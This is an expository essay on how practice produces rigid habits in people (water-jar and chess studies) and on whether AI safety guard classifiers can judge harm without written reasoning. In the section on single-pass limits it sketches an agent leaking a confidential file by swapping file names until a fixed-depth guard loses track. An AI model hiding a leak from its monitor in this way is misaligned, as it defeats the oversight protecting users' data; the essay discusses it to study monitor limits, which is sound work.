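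A tougher test of the theory used alphabet arithmetic. People judged equations such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C comes two letters after A. Beginners count through the alphabet, and each step takes them 400 to 500 milliseconds. The participants practised 80 equations, all starting with letters from one half of the alphabet, 72 times each over 12 sessions (5,760 trials). By the end, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, which suggests that they had stopped counting. In the thirteenth session, they judged equations from the other half of the alphabet and went back to counting. They became much slower, and each extra step again added about 400 milliseconds.

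This loss is mild, because the participants could still do the task and lost only the speed they had gained from practice. According to the theory, they could still do it because the general method is the only process that can finish when memory holds nothing about a case. Someone would do worse if they had forgotten the general method, or if a new case was similar enough to an old one to bring back the wrong answer.

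In John Anderson's 1982 theory of skill, a beginner holds a rule in mind as a statement and works out what it requires at each step. With practice, the learner compiles the rule into a procedure they can carry out without recalling the statement, and steps that always follow one another merge into one. Someone who had compiled the procedure for alphabet arithmetic (A + 2 = C) would count faster with any letters, including unpractised ones, whereas someone who had memorized the answers would be faster only with the practised equations.

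The results of the thirteenth session suggest that participants relied on memorized answers in this task, though Logan accepts that general procedures may develop in other domains. Eighty equations are few enough to learn by heart, and some participants deliberately did so. Several reported making up memory aids for the equations that add 5, which were the hardest. Logan, who also tried the task, remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. In a task where cases seldom repeat, people would have less to memorize and more reason to develop a procedure. The poor transfer does not refute Anderson's theory as a whole, because the theory also allows practice to strengthen the link between a particular case and its response.

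One weakness of compiled rules is that people apply them without recalling the original statement, so a change to the statement may not change what they do. In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg tested this kind of change by having experts and novices play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Renaming the suits disrupted the experts less than changing who leads the next trick. This deeper change also hurt the experts more than the novices, who had built less of their play around the usual rule.

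### Luchins's water jars

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a large set of experiments on the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a practised solution where a better one exists or where it fails. (*Einstellung* is German for an attitude or setting.) The best-known experiments use arithmetic puzzles about three jars, A, B and C, which hold different amounts of water and have no markings. The task is to measure out a given amount by filling the jars and pouring from one to another. Three of the puzzles show how the experiment works:

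| A, B, C | Goal | Long method: B − A − 2C | Short method: A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100, works | 18, fails |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20, works | 20, works |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42, fails | 25, works |

To solve the first puzzle, a person fills jar B, then pours from it to fill jar A once and jar C twice. Luchins gave people about half a dozen puzzles that only this long method could solve. He then gave them two puzzles like the second in the table, which a short method also solves, followed by the third, which the long method can't solve.

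Nearly everyone in the control groups, who had not done the practice puzzles, used the short method when it was available, but people who had practised usually did not. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, cites one of Luchins's studies of college freshmen, in which 77% of solutions to the first two puzzles that allowed either method used the long one.

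A warning helped some participants. Luchins had one group write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth puzzle, and more than half of them used the short method on the remaining puzzles. Others took the warning as just more words to remember. Most other remedies did little. Shulman mentions a version with real jars and fluid, which disappointed the experimenters. In 1950, Luchins and Edith Luchins called their earlier attempts to prevent or weaken the effect "quite ineffective" on the whole, in an abstract that Psychology Software Tools reproduces.

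Continuing to use a method that works isn't necessarily a mistake. Shulman points out that people who are used to the long method can apply it in a few seconds, and might need longer to look for a shortcut. In *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies*, some participants learned in advance that one elaborate formula would solve all six of their puzzles. They worked quickly and missed the simpler solutions to the last three, and they reported keeping the formula for speed and convenience. The third puzzle in the table is a better test of rigidity, because the long method gives the wrong amount for it.

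Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, measured how the effect depends on the amount of practice. They randomly assigned 81 students to do 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice puzzles. Each student then did two puzzles that either method would solve, one that only the short method would solve, and two more that either method would solve.

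| Number of practice puzzles | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the short-method-only puzzle | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The first two rows of results show that students came to prefer the familiar method almost at once, but became unable to leave it only after much more practice. After one practice puzzle, most students missed or passed up the short method while the long one still worked. When the long method failed, nearly all students who had done up to ten practice puzzles found the short one, but many of those who had done 20 or 40 got stuck.

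The groups were small, with between 9 and 21 students each, judging from the percentages and totals. The exact figures for any one group are therefore unreliable, but the overall pattern is still striking. Of the 14 students who had done 40 practice puzzles, 8 failed a puzzle that 20 of the 21 unpractised students solved. Boredom or tiredness could explain some of these failures, because the students with more practice had also been working for longer. A comparison group that did 40 varied puzzles first would have shown how many failures were due to boredom or tiredness.

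The students had not automatized the long method, at least not in the way that Shiffrin and Schneider's participants had automatized letter search. After 40 practice puzzles, they still took an average of 18 seconds to solve one. They had to work out, probably consciously, what to subtract from what in each puzzle, but they had stopped asking which method to use. The water jar puzzles show that people can become rigid in how they approach a problem while still thinking hard about it.

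### The first idea and the chess player's eyes

Chess players with years of experience show the same pattern. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded the eye movements of experts working on chess problems. After finding one solution, the players said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the features of the position that mattered for the solution they already had.

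This suggests that something familiar in the position brings an idea to mind, the idea directs the player's attention to the squares that bear on it, and what the player sees there keeps the idea in mind. A better solution that depends on other squares gets little attention. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), a later review by the same researchers, adds that the bias operates unconsciously and is useful because it produces a quick response in familiar situations.

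The players were deliberating and trying to be open-minded, but their deliberation failed because it drew on a biased selection of the evidence. This makes it hard to explain the Einstellung effect as simply a result of people not thinking. *Why do people fail to see simple solutions* (Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić, 2020) also supports this conclusion. People who were asked to think aloud while solving water-jar puzzles showed the effect just as much as people who were not.

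Greater expertise seems to reduce the effect without removing it. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, also tracked the eyes of expert and novice chess players, and found that a familiar solution could block a better one even for experts. But in another study from 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet compared experts of different strengths and found that the familiar solution held stronger players back less. The strongest players had probably practised the most, so if practice alone made people rigid, they should have been the most rigid.

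Strong players may have found the better solution for several reasons. They know more patterns, so that solution may be familiar to them too. They may check a position faster and have time to look elsewhere. Flexible people may also be more likely to become strong players. Comparing existing players can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the players their level of skill.

The rule change hurt bridge experts more than novices, but this doesn't contradict the results for the strongest chess players. The chess problems followed the normal rules, and knowing more about chess could help a player find the better move. In the altered bridge game, some of what the experts knew had become false. Expertise can therefore help people with an unusual case under the old rules and still hinder them when the rules change.

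### When more practice does not make people rigid

Repetition alone can easily create rigid habits in some animals in the laboratory. Shulman let ten rats run up a short path to food ten times each, then used a harness to force each one along a long zigzag path about fifty times. When the rats could choose again, they took the long path far more often than they had at first, although they had already learned the short one.

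Human habits have proved harder to create by overtraining, which means continuing to train a response long after it has been learned. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in 2018 that tried to do this. The usual sign of a habit is that people keep making a response after its outcome has lost its value, and longer training did not make the participants more likely to do so. These results show that a few more sessions of repetition don't reliably produce habits, but laboratory training is short, and people may still form such habits over years at a job or a sport.

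This result is compatible with the letter experiment, even though practice had a large and lasting effect there, because the two experiments measured different things. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants wanted to follow the new rule but did it badly, because the old targets kept catching their attention. De Wit and colleagues tested whether people would keep doing something when they no longer had a reason to. Someone could be slow to adjust to a new rule and still have no trouble stopping an action they no longer have a reason to do.

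Results from studies of young children are also mixed. In a standard test, a baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, then watches an adult hide it in another, and often still reaches for the old place. Crooks and McNeil discuss an analysis of many such experiments, which found that the number of earlier searches made no difference to how often babies made this mistake. They also describe a later experiment in which the mistake became more common with repetition and then less common.

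One possible explanation for the later decline is that an automatized response leaves people with spare attention, which they can use to notice that the response no longer fits. Crooks and McNeil looked for a similar recovery in their students and found none. But their most practiced students still needed 18 seconds per puzzle, so they may never have reached the point where this theory would lead us to expect a recovery. Skilled performance outside the laboratory gives the theory some support. Logan notes that people on "automatic pilot" usually still act coherently and in line with their goals, and that skilled people, despite performing automatically, do better than novices.

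Some people resist the Einstellung effect from the beginning. According to Erikson's *Problem-Solving* (2011), Luchins thought that these people looked directly at each new problem for the proper way to solve it instead of relying on what had worked before. This describes how they differ from other people more than it explains why. Intelligence doesn't seem to be the reason, because Luchins found no significant relation between children's IQ scores and their susceptibility to the effect.

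Erikson tested whether the same people also resist functional fixedness, a related error in which people overlook an unusual use for a familiar object. They had to fix a candle to a wall, and the solution was to use a box of tacks as a shelf. In Erikson's sample, 60% of people either resisted both errors or fell for both, which Erikson takes as evidence of a shared cause. But if the errors were unrelated and each affected half the people, 50% would have the same result on both by chance, so 60% is weak evidence that flexibility is a general trait.

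### The conditions for rigidity

Practised people are likely to get a new case wrong if it looks familiar, whereas they are likely just to slow down if they can see that it is new. In the alphabet task, people couldn't recall an answer for the unpractised letters, so they went back to counting. In the water-jar task, the puzzle that defeats the long method has the same three jars and the same kind of goal as the earlier puzzles, so people have no sign that the method will fail.

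Uniform practice makes this worse because it gives people no reason to check which method a problem needs. The order of the problems also matters. Erikson cites a 1991 study by Luchins and Luchins in which people who started with the simpler problems solved later ones more efficiently, while those who started with the difficult ones showed the usual effect. The first group may just have carried forward a simple method instead of a complicated one, without becoming more flexible in general.

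Lack of time makes people more rigid. When Luchins gave water-jar puzzles to 98 schoolchildren as a speed test, 97% of them failed the puzzle that requires the short method, compared with 58% in a calmer version. But the children in the speed test faced more than a time limit. The experimenters told them that the results would affect their grades and commented on how slow they were compared with younger children, and some of them were in tears. A study by Milton Rokeach, which Shulman describes, tests the effect of time more directly. Rokeach varied how long people had between seeing a problem and writing down an answer, and those with the least time gave the most rigid solutions.

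Stress may mainly make it harder for people to drop a method. In an experiment by Robert Harris that Shulman also describes, stressed people were no more likely than others to use the long method when both methods worked, but they took longer to find the short one when the long method stopped working. Crooks and McNeil's results also showed a difference between preferring a method and getting stuck on it. One practice puzzle changed what students preferred, but only long practice left them stuck.

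How people learn a skill may matter as much as how long they practise it. Erikson reviews research in which people who learned the principles behind a type of problem were slower at first than people who learned a fixed procedure, but later transferred their knowledge to new problems more easily. Edward Tolman, a psychologist who studied how rats learn mazes, drew a similar distinction between narrow and broad mental maps. A rat with a narrow map knows only one path to the food and is stuck if something blocks it, while a rat with a broad map also knows the surroundings and can find another way. When the path is clear, both maps lead to the food equally well, so an observer could not tell which one the rat had.

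In 1986, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts are fast and accurate as long as the task stays the same. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones when the task changes. Hatano and Inagaki argued that people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varies, if they can experiment without being punished for mistakes, and if those around them value understanding as well as quick results. Someone who handles the same kind of case all day under pressure to be fast has few of these advantages. They may become very good at the job without anyone noticing that they lack this understanding until an unusual case arrives.

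## Can step-by-step reasoning be compressed into a single pass?

People who have automatized a skill can usually go back to working things out, as Logan's participants did when the letters changed. A fast classifier has no slower method to fall back on, because it produces its verdict in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists have proved limits on what one pass can do in a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. Whether these limits matter for safety judgements depends on how many steps the judgements need and whether a model can be trained to do those steps internally.

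### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and someone reads out instructions for rearranging them. After "swap the first two cups", the order is B A C D E. After "move the last cup to the front", it is E B A C D. The sequence of instructions matters, because doing the second instruction first would give A E B C D. The obvious way to find the final order is to follow the instructions one at a time and keep track of the order after each one.

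Working out whether a lamp is on after many presses of its switch is much easier, because only the number of presses matters. Several people could each count part of a list of the presses and then add their totals.

A transformer is well suited to the lamp problem because each layer works on all the tokens at once. The cup problem is harder because each layer can build only on what the layers below it have computed. A model with 30 layers gets 30 rounds of computation, however long the list of instructions is.

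A model can get around the limit by writing down its intermediate steps. If it writes down the order of the cups after the first instruction, that text becomes part of its input, and the next pass can start from there with all 30 layers available again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that T written steps allow a transformer of fixed depth to solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In their proof, each written step records the output of one gate, which later steps can look up. They also trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem that uses permutations of five numbers. The models could solve it with written steps, but without them they mostly got about 20% right, the same as guessing one number out of five.

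The number of steps needed depends on the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what different amounts of writing make possible:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
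| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is only about 10. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem that so few steps would help solve. Their proofs use a slightly idealized transformer, and the claim that the cup problem needs written steps depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits.

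*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to any trained model. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with filler text, its accuracy can't exceed this ceiling, no matter how the model was trained. The same limit applies to a student model that learned from written reasoning but answers in one pass, and to a model with a fixed number of latent steps, such as CoLaGuard, which has six.

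To test this, He and colleagues used a version of the cup problem with 60 possible states, so a random guess is right 1.67% of the time. Small transformers that wrote down each state got every answer right, even with 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written states with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models trained to track the states without writing them down could follow about 8 instructions with 2 layers, about 30 with 4 layers, and about 110 with 8 layers.

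### What the theorems leave open about safety judgements

A limit of 110 steps would not constrain most guards. The written reasoning in GuardReasoner's training data averages 3.6 steps per example, and the photo request from the home-address example takes about three. A longer message wouldn't necessarily need a longer chain of dependent steps.

A guard's steps are more complex than rearranging cups, and its layers also have to process the language. But the theorems describe what happens as a problem grows without limit, so they don't show that a judgement of three or four steps needs written reasoning. He and colleagues list guardrails among the tasks that one pass should be able to handle, though they did not test any.

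Even when a single pass could do a task in principle, training may not teach a model to do it. One of the easier problems in *Ceiling of a Task* has a ceiling of 100%, but models without written steps reached only 25% on the longest inputs because training did not find the solution. He and colleagues also gave a version of the 60-state problem to Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. With four instructions, it got 62% right when it could reason in writing and no more than 3% when it could not. It did just as badly without writing on problems that have a ceiling of 100%. The depth theorems can't explain a failure at four steps, so the more likely explanation is that the model had never learned to solve such problems without written steps.

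Some safety judgements resemble the cup problem. Suppose an AI agent has access to five files, one of them confidential. It swaps their names dozens of times and then publishes one. A guard that reads the log has to follow the swaps to determine whether the agent leaked the confidential file. With enough swaps, a guard of fixed depth will fail unless it can write down intermediate results or use a tool that tracks the files.

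### Learned shortcuts and where they fail

In statistics, inference means working out how likely something hidden is from what one can observe. Starting from scratch each time is wasteful if similar questions keep recurring. Amortized inference reuses earlier work across many questions, much as a business spreads the cost of a machine over the years it uses it.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people do this. They told 146 participants that an enemy was trying to bribe a group of officers. The general at the top had a 50% chance of defecting, and every other officer had a 70% chance if their superior defected and a 30% chance if not. Suppose both subordinates of one officer have defected. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this officer has defected too is

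0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

A harder question might be about the general, given the same two defections and some information about another officer. Someone who has already answered the easier question can start from that answer.

Among the half of participants who got the easier question first, answers to it helped predict answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. Among those who got it last, there was no significant correlation. In another experiment, people who had seen the easier question first answered the harder one faster than a similar question for which they had nothing to reuse. These effects are modest, but they show that reuse can spread errors as well as save time. People who had misjudged the first officer tended to carry the error into their judgement of the general.

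In machine learning, amortized inference usually means training a network to produce the answer in a single pass, so that nothing needs to be worked out case by case. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) gives a formula for the resulting loss of accuracy:

inference gap = approximation gap + amortization gap

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)]

Here p is the correct set of probabilities for a case, q is the network's quick answer, and q* is the best answer of the permitted form one could find by working on that case alone. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which HarmAug's loss also uses, but with the two distributions swapped. The approximation gap exists because the permitted form may be too simple to express p. The amortization gap is the extra error from using one network for all cases.

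For a guard with two labels, the formula becomes simpler. The permitted form is any probability between 0 and 1, so q* can equal p exactly and the approximation gap is zero. The whole loss is then the amortization gap. Suppose that full reasoning would give the familiar request for a woman's address a 0.95 probability of being harmful, and that the fast classifier gives it 0.94. The gap is about 0.001. If full reasoning would give the photo request 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.3, the gap is about 1.03, a thousand times larger. Training reduces the average gap over the training examples. If those include nothing like the photo request, training may do nothing to reduce the gap there. (This treats the full reasoning as correct, which it may not be.)

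Making the network larger has mixed effects. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which introduced this way of dividing up the loss, measured the gaps in models of images. The amortization gap made up nearly half of the total for handwritten digits and most of it for more varied pictures, and the paper reports that a larger network reduced it. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a network with too much capacity can overfit its training cases and generalize worse. A larger network may therefore do better on familiar cases without doing better on unfamiliar ones.

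### Teaching a model to skip its steps

Early work on distilled reasoning used written steps as extra training material for small models. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), a large language model supplied the reasoning, and small models trained on it outperformed models more than 500 times their size on some benchmarks. This shows that written reasoning can make training more efficient, but it doesn't measure what is lost when a model skips the reasoning, because the small models had trained specifically for those tasks.

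Other researchers tried to move the reasoning inside the model. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an extra network learns to predict the internal states that a teacher model has while writing out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) got better results with a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first trained a model to write out all its steps, then kept training it while deleting the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning. For 12 × 34, the model first learned to write 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. By the end of training, it had to write 408 immediately.

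Deng and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only 117 million parameters. After training on 808,000 multiplications of two nine-digit numbers, it got 99% of new ones right without writing any steps. A version that wrote out its steps got 100% but was 11 times slower, and a version trained from the start on answers alone got 0%. With 11-digit numbers, the model couldn't learn to skip every step, but when it wrote some of them, it got more than 70% right at four times the speed of writing them all.

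Long multiplication is closer to the lamp problem than to the cup problem, even though it looks serial. One can work out all the partial products side by side and then add them up, and circuits of fixed depth can provably multiply numbers of any length. The 0% from training on answers alone was therefore a failure to learn a solution that the model could represent. The written steps led the model to that solution.

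The method did less well on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren:

| Model | Trained on answers alone | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Mistral kept just under half of the advantage it got from written steps. Phi-3, which had gained the most from them, lost nearly all of its advantage. One likely reason multiplication compressed better is that every multiplication uses the same procedure, whereas a word problem must first be turned into a calculation, which is different each time. The multiplication tests also used numbers of the same length as in training, so the 99% result applies only to familiar lengths.

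### A distilled judge and a failure at maths

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters as both teacher and student, so the student lost the written steps but none of the teacher's size or knowledge. For each task, the researchers had the model work through questions using a slow method, then discarded the intermediate text and trained it to give the final answers directly. They had no correct answers to train on, so they kept only questions on which the slow method gave consistent answers. On some tasks this meant sampling several answers and taking the majority.

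| Task | Before training, answering directly | Slow method | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Following a series of coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answering questions that come with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two responses is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| The same, on a different dataset | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
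| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The student could beat its teacher because it learned from filtered answers. On the last-letter task, training on unfiltered answers gave 87.5% accuracy instead of 98%. Training itself also helped, since a model trained on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, rose from 30% to 69.5%.

Judging responses is the task most like a guard model's. The slow method, Branch-Solve-Merge, lists criteria for a good response, scores the responses on each criterion separately, and then averages the scores. This takes about 2,100 tokens, while the distilled judge uses four. The distilled judge still agreed with people more often than the slow method did, even on a dataset it had not trained on. It was also more consistent, changing its verdict 12% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, compared with 30% for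 the slow method. Much of this gain in consistency probably comes from filtering the training data to include only pairs on which the slow method had picked the same winner in both orders.

The tasks on which distillation worked don't have to be solved in sequence. The model can score each criterion, or find each word's last letter, independently. The coin-flip task is like the lamp problem, since only the number of flips matters. In a maths word problem, by contrast, later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones.

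The failure on GSM8K may overstate the difficulty. Yu and colleagues had just 7,461 training examples, only 57% of which had correct answers. Deng and colleagues reached 51% accuracy with a model a tenth of the size by removing the steps gradually and using 378,000 training examples. Some of the other tasks may look easier to compress than they are. Answers to the coin-flip questions still averaged 50 tokens after distillation, which leaves room for a little reasoning, whereas the judge's four tokens are too few for any.

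*NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports a smaller loss on a broader range of reasoning questions. Students that learned only the teacher's final answers had 4.6% lower accuracy than students that learned the reasoning too, and wrote responses 27 times shorter. *NaturalThoughts* also trained a student on reasoning for difficult questions and final answers alone for easy ones. Only 36% of its training responses contained reasoning, but it reached 38.9% accuracy, slightly better than students trained on reasoning for every question. DT-Guard's training similarly included reasoning for every borderline case.

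### Which tasks gain from written reasoning

Leaving out the written steps should reduce accuracy little on tasks where writing them doesn't help. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers of models answering with and without a chain of thought. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points for symbolic reasoning (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 for maths and 6.9 for logic. For everything else, accuracy averaged 56.1% without a chain of thought and 56.8% with one.

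Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Written reasoning raised GSM8K scores by as much as 66.9 points but did little for questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Written reasoning helped mainly with carrying out a calculation or deduction, and less with deciding how to approach a problem.

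Recognising that a message is threatening is mostly a matter of understanding language, but applying a policy can involve some logic, so safety judgements fall somewhere in between. Policies often require several conditions to hold at once. For example, a policy might flag a message if the person it asks about is private, the answer would reveal a location, and that location is a home. One of the datasets has the same structure. It consists of murder mysteries in which the culprit must have had a motive, the means and an opportunity, and chains of thought gave moderate gains on it.

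One exception in the survey was a set of moral questions from MMLU, where written reasoning helped. Each question asks about two separate situations, and Sprague and colleagues attribute the gain to having to combine two answers, not to the moral judgements themselves. If they are right, a guard may need written steps more for combining its judgements about the parts of a request than for making each judgement.

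These results come from older models prompted to reason, and models since trained at length to reason may gain more on other tasks. Averages can also hide gains on unusual cases. If reasoning corrects the verdict on 1 case in 100 and changes no others, accuracy rises by only one percentage point, but those cases may matter most.

### Do latent steps compute anything?

Latent steps offer a compromise, since they give the model extra passes without making it write out its reasoning. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined COCONUT, which replaces written steps with latent ones in stages, much as CoLaGuard does. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles and then tested them on MMLU, using five latent steps. To test whether the latent steps affected the answers, they swapped the steps between questions, so that a model might answer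 a history question with latent steps from a chemistry question.

Swapping the latent steps never lowered accuracy by more than 3.4 points, while swapping written steps in the same way lowered it by between 19 and 50 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps are mostly placeholders and that the computation that determines the answer happens elsewhere.

That conclusion may be too strong for latent reasoning in general. The models had learned to use latent steps on logic puzzles, and even written steps help little on MMLU outside maths, so the latent steps may have had nothing useful to do there. Written steps from the wrong question also contain an explicit wrong answer, which could mislead a model that didn't need the steps. When Zhang and colleagues repeated some of the original COCONUT experiments with GPT-2, latent steps did far better than written ones on one set of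 logic puzzles (96.3% against 77.7%) but worse on GSM8K (34.2% against 42.0%).

CoLaGuard depends on its latent steps, but the benefit may come only from the extra passes rather than from what each step contains. Swapping latent steps between harmful and harmless messages would help test this.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model with latent steps learns shortcuts that fail when the data change. They altered the MMLU training questions so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C, then tested the model on questions with evenly distributed answers. About 70% of its mistakes were choices of C, compared with 30% for a model trained on the original questions. In another experiment, each training question came with a passage related to the correct answer but never stating it. The model trained with these passages got nearly everything right when the passage pointed to the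 correct answer, 13% right when there was no passage, and almost nothing right when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without them got slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

A guard with latent steps could fail in the same way if the words "home address" nearly always came with the label "harmful" in its training data. The passage experiment doesn't show that latent reasoning makes this more likely, though. The model followed the misleading passage in 20% of cases after the first round of training, when it was still writing its steps, and in nearly all cases from the second round on, when latent steps had begun to replace them. But by then it had also seen the misleading data twice. Training a model that kept writing its steps for the same number of rounds would show whether the latent steps caused the increase.

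### Which judgements should compress well

A fast classifier can take over a judgement if a single pass can compute it and training teaches the model how. The model's depth limits what it can compute in one pass, and what it learns depends on the examples and how training uses them. The table applies both conditions to some judgements a guard might have to make.

| Judgement | Can one pass do it? | Will training teach it? |
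|---|---|---|
| Recognising a request for a named woman's home address | Yes | Yes, because examples are common |
| Checking several separate conditions in a policy | Yes | Probably, if the examples vary each condition independently |
| Noticing that holiday photos would reveal a home | Probably | Only if the model can already make the connection or learns it from similar cases |
| Adding up the amounts of a chemical requested over a long conversation | Yes | With difficulty, and perhaps only by removing written steps gradually |
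| Tracking a confidential file through hundreds of name swaps | No, beyond a length that depends on the number of layers | No |

Checking separate conditions should be easy to compress for the same reason that Branch-Solve-Merge was. The training examples still need to vary. If every private person in them appears in a request for an address, the classifier can get the right verdicts by checking only one of the two conditions, and it will go wrong when a request meets only one of them.

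The photo request is harder to predict because it takes only a few reasoning steps, but the training data may contain nothing like it. The result then depends heavily on the model's training before it was adapted into a guard. A large language model has probably been trained on many descriptions of people standing outside their homes, and it may already represent a picture taken from a front step as a clue to where someone lives. Guard training would then only need to link that representation to the verdict. A much smaller model such as LeanGuard has less of this knowledge, so its training data may have to include examples that connect such a picture to where someone lives.

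## Does a guard that does not reason do worse on familiar cases?

Several teams report that written reasoning makes guards more accurate on standard benchmarks, which consist mostly of familiar cases. Many of the test messages come from the same public collections as the guards' training examples, and most of the others are short requests for the usual kinds of harm. The result is unexpected because a guard should need little written reasoning for a familiar case, such as a request for a named woman's home address.

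### Reported gains from reasoning

Some of the evidence comes from general-purpose models that researchers told to reason before judging. Sai and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and report that its average F1 over five sets of prompts rose from 74.2 without reasoning to 80.6 with it. Over five sets of responses, the average rose from 65.9 to 74.3.

The gain from reasoning was uneven, though. On prompts, F1 rose by 14.5 points on OpenAI Moderation and fell slightly on HarmBench. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the average F1 across six sets of prompts, weighted by size, rose only from 76.6 to 76.9 for GPT-4, an older model, but from 70.0 to 78.0 for GPT-4o. Reasoning may have helped GPT-4o mainly because its verdicts without reasoning were poor. Neither model had been trained as a guard, so reasoning might also have helped GPT-4o work out what a benchmark counts as harmful, which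 a trained guard has already learned from labelled examples.

*ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares two guards fine-tuned from Llama Guard 3. One learned only from the labels in the BeaverTails dataset. The other, also called ThinkGuard, learned from the same labels and from explanations that larger models wrote after seeing the correct labels. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
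|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Average | 72.3 | 74.8 |

ThinkGuard averaged 2.5 points more than the other guard, but it did worse on BeaverTails, the dataset both had trained on. Its advantage came from ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. The explanations therefore seem to have helped with new datasets but not with the most familiar cases.

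ThinkGuard gives its verdict first and its explanation afterwards, so this result also does not show that reasoning before a verdict helps. An operator can stop ThinkGuard after the verdict and use it as a fast classifier. Wen and colleagues also trained a version that explained first. On BeaverTails, that version had lower accuracy than the label-only guard (78.1% against 79.1%), a lower F1 (81.7 against 83.7) and a much lower macro-F1 (69.3 against 75.4). ThinkGuard's success is evidence that training on reasoning can help a guard, as it did for DT-Guard, but not that the guard needs to write out its reasoning in use.

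*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that guards trained to reason beat guards without reasoning built on the same base model, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The advantage was greatest on custom policies. On standard benchmarks, guards that wrote one sentence of reasoning did about as well as those that wrote out their full reasoning, which suggests that familiar cases don't need long reasoning.

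### LeanGuard's same-model test

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Na trained the same base model, a 1.24-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on GuardReasoner's data with and without reasoning. Each version went through the data once, and Na repeated the training with three random seeds. The average F1 for detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

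The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.4 points. With only three runs of each kind, the experiment could have missed a real difference of half a point, but it would probably have detected a two-point difference.

One pass through the data may be too little for a model to learn to reason well. But even the published GuardReasoner of the same size, which had the full reasoning training, including preference training, scored 82.05 when Na tested it, only about 0.6 points above the model trained on labels for a single pass.

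Na ran the same comparison on T5, an older model with 220 million parameters, which did worse with reasoning (72.97) than without it (80.02). Na attributes the gap to a known weakness of models that learn from correct text but have to continue their own text in use, where early mistakes can lead to later ones. Na therefore treats the result only as supporting evidence.

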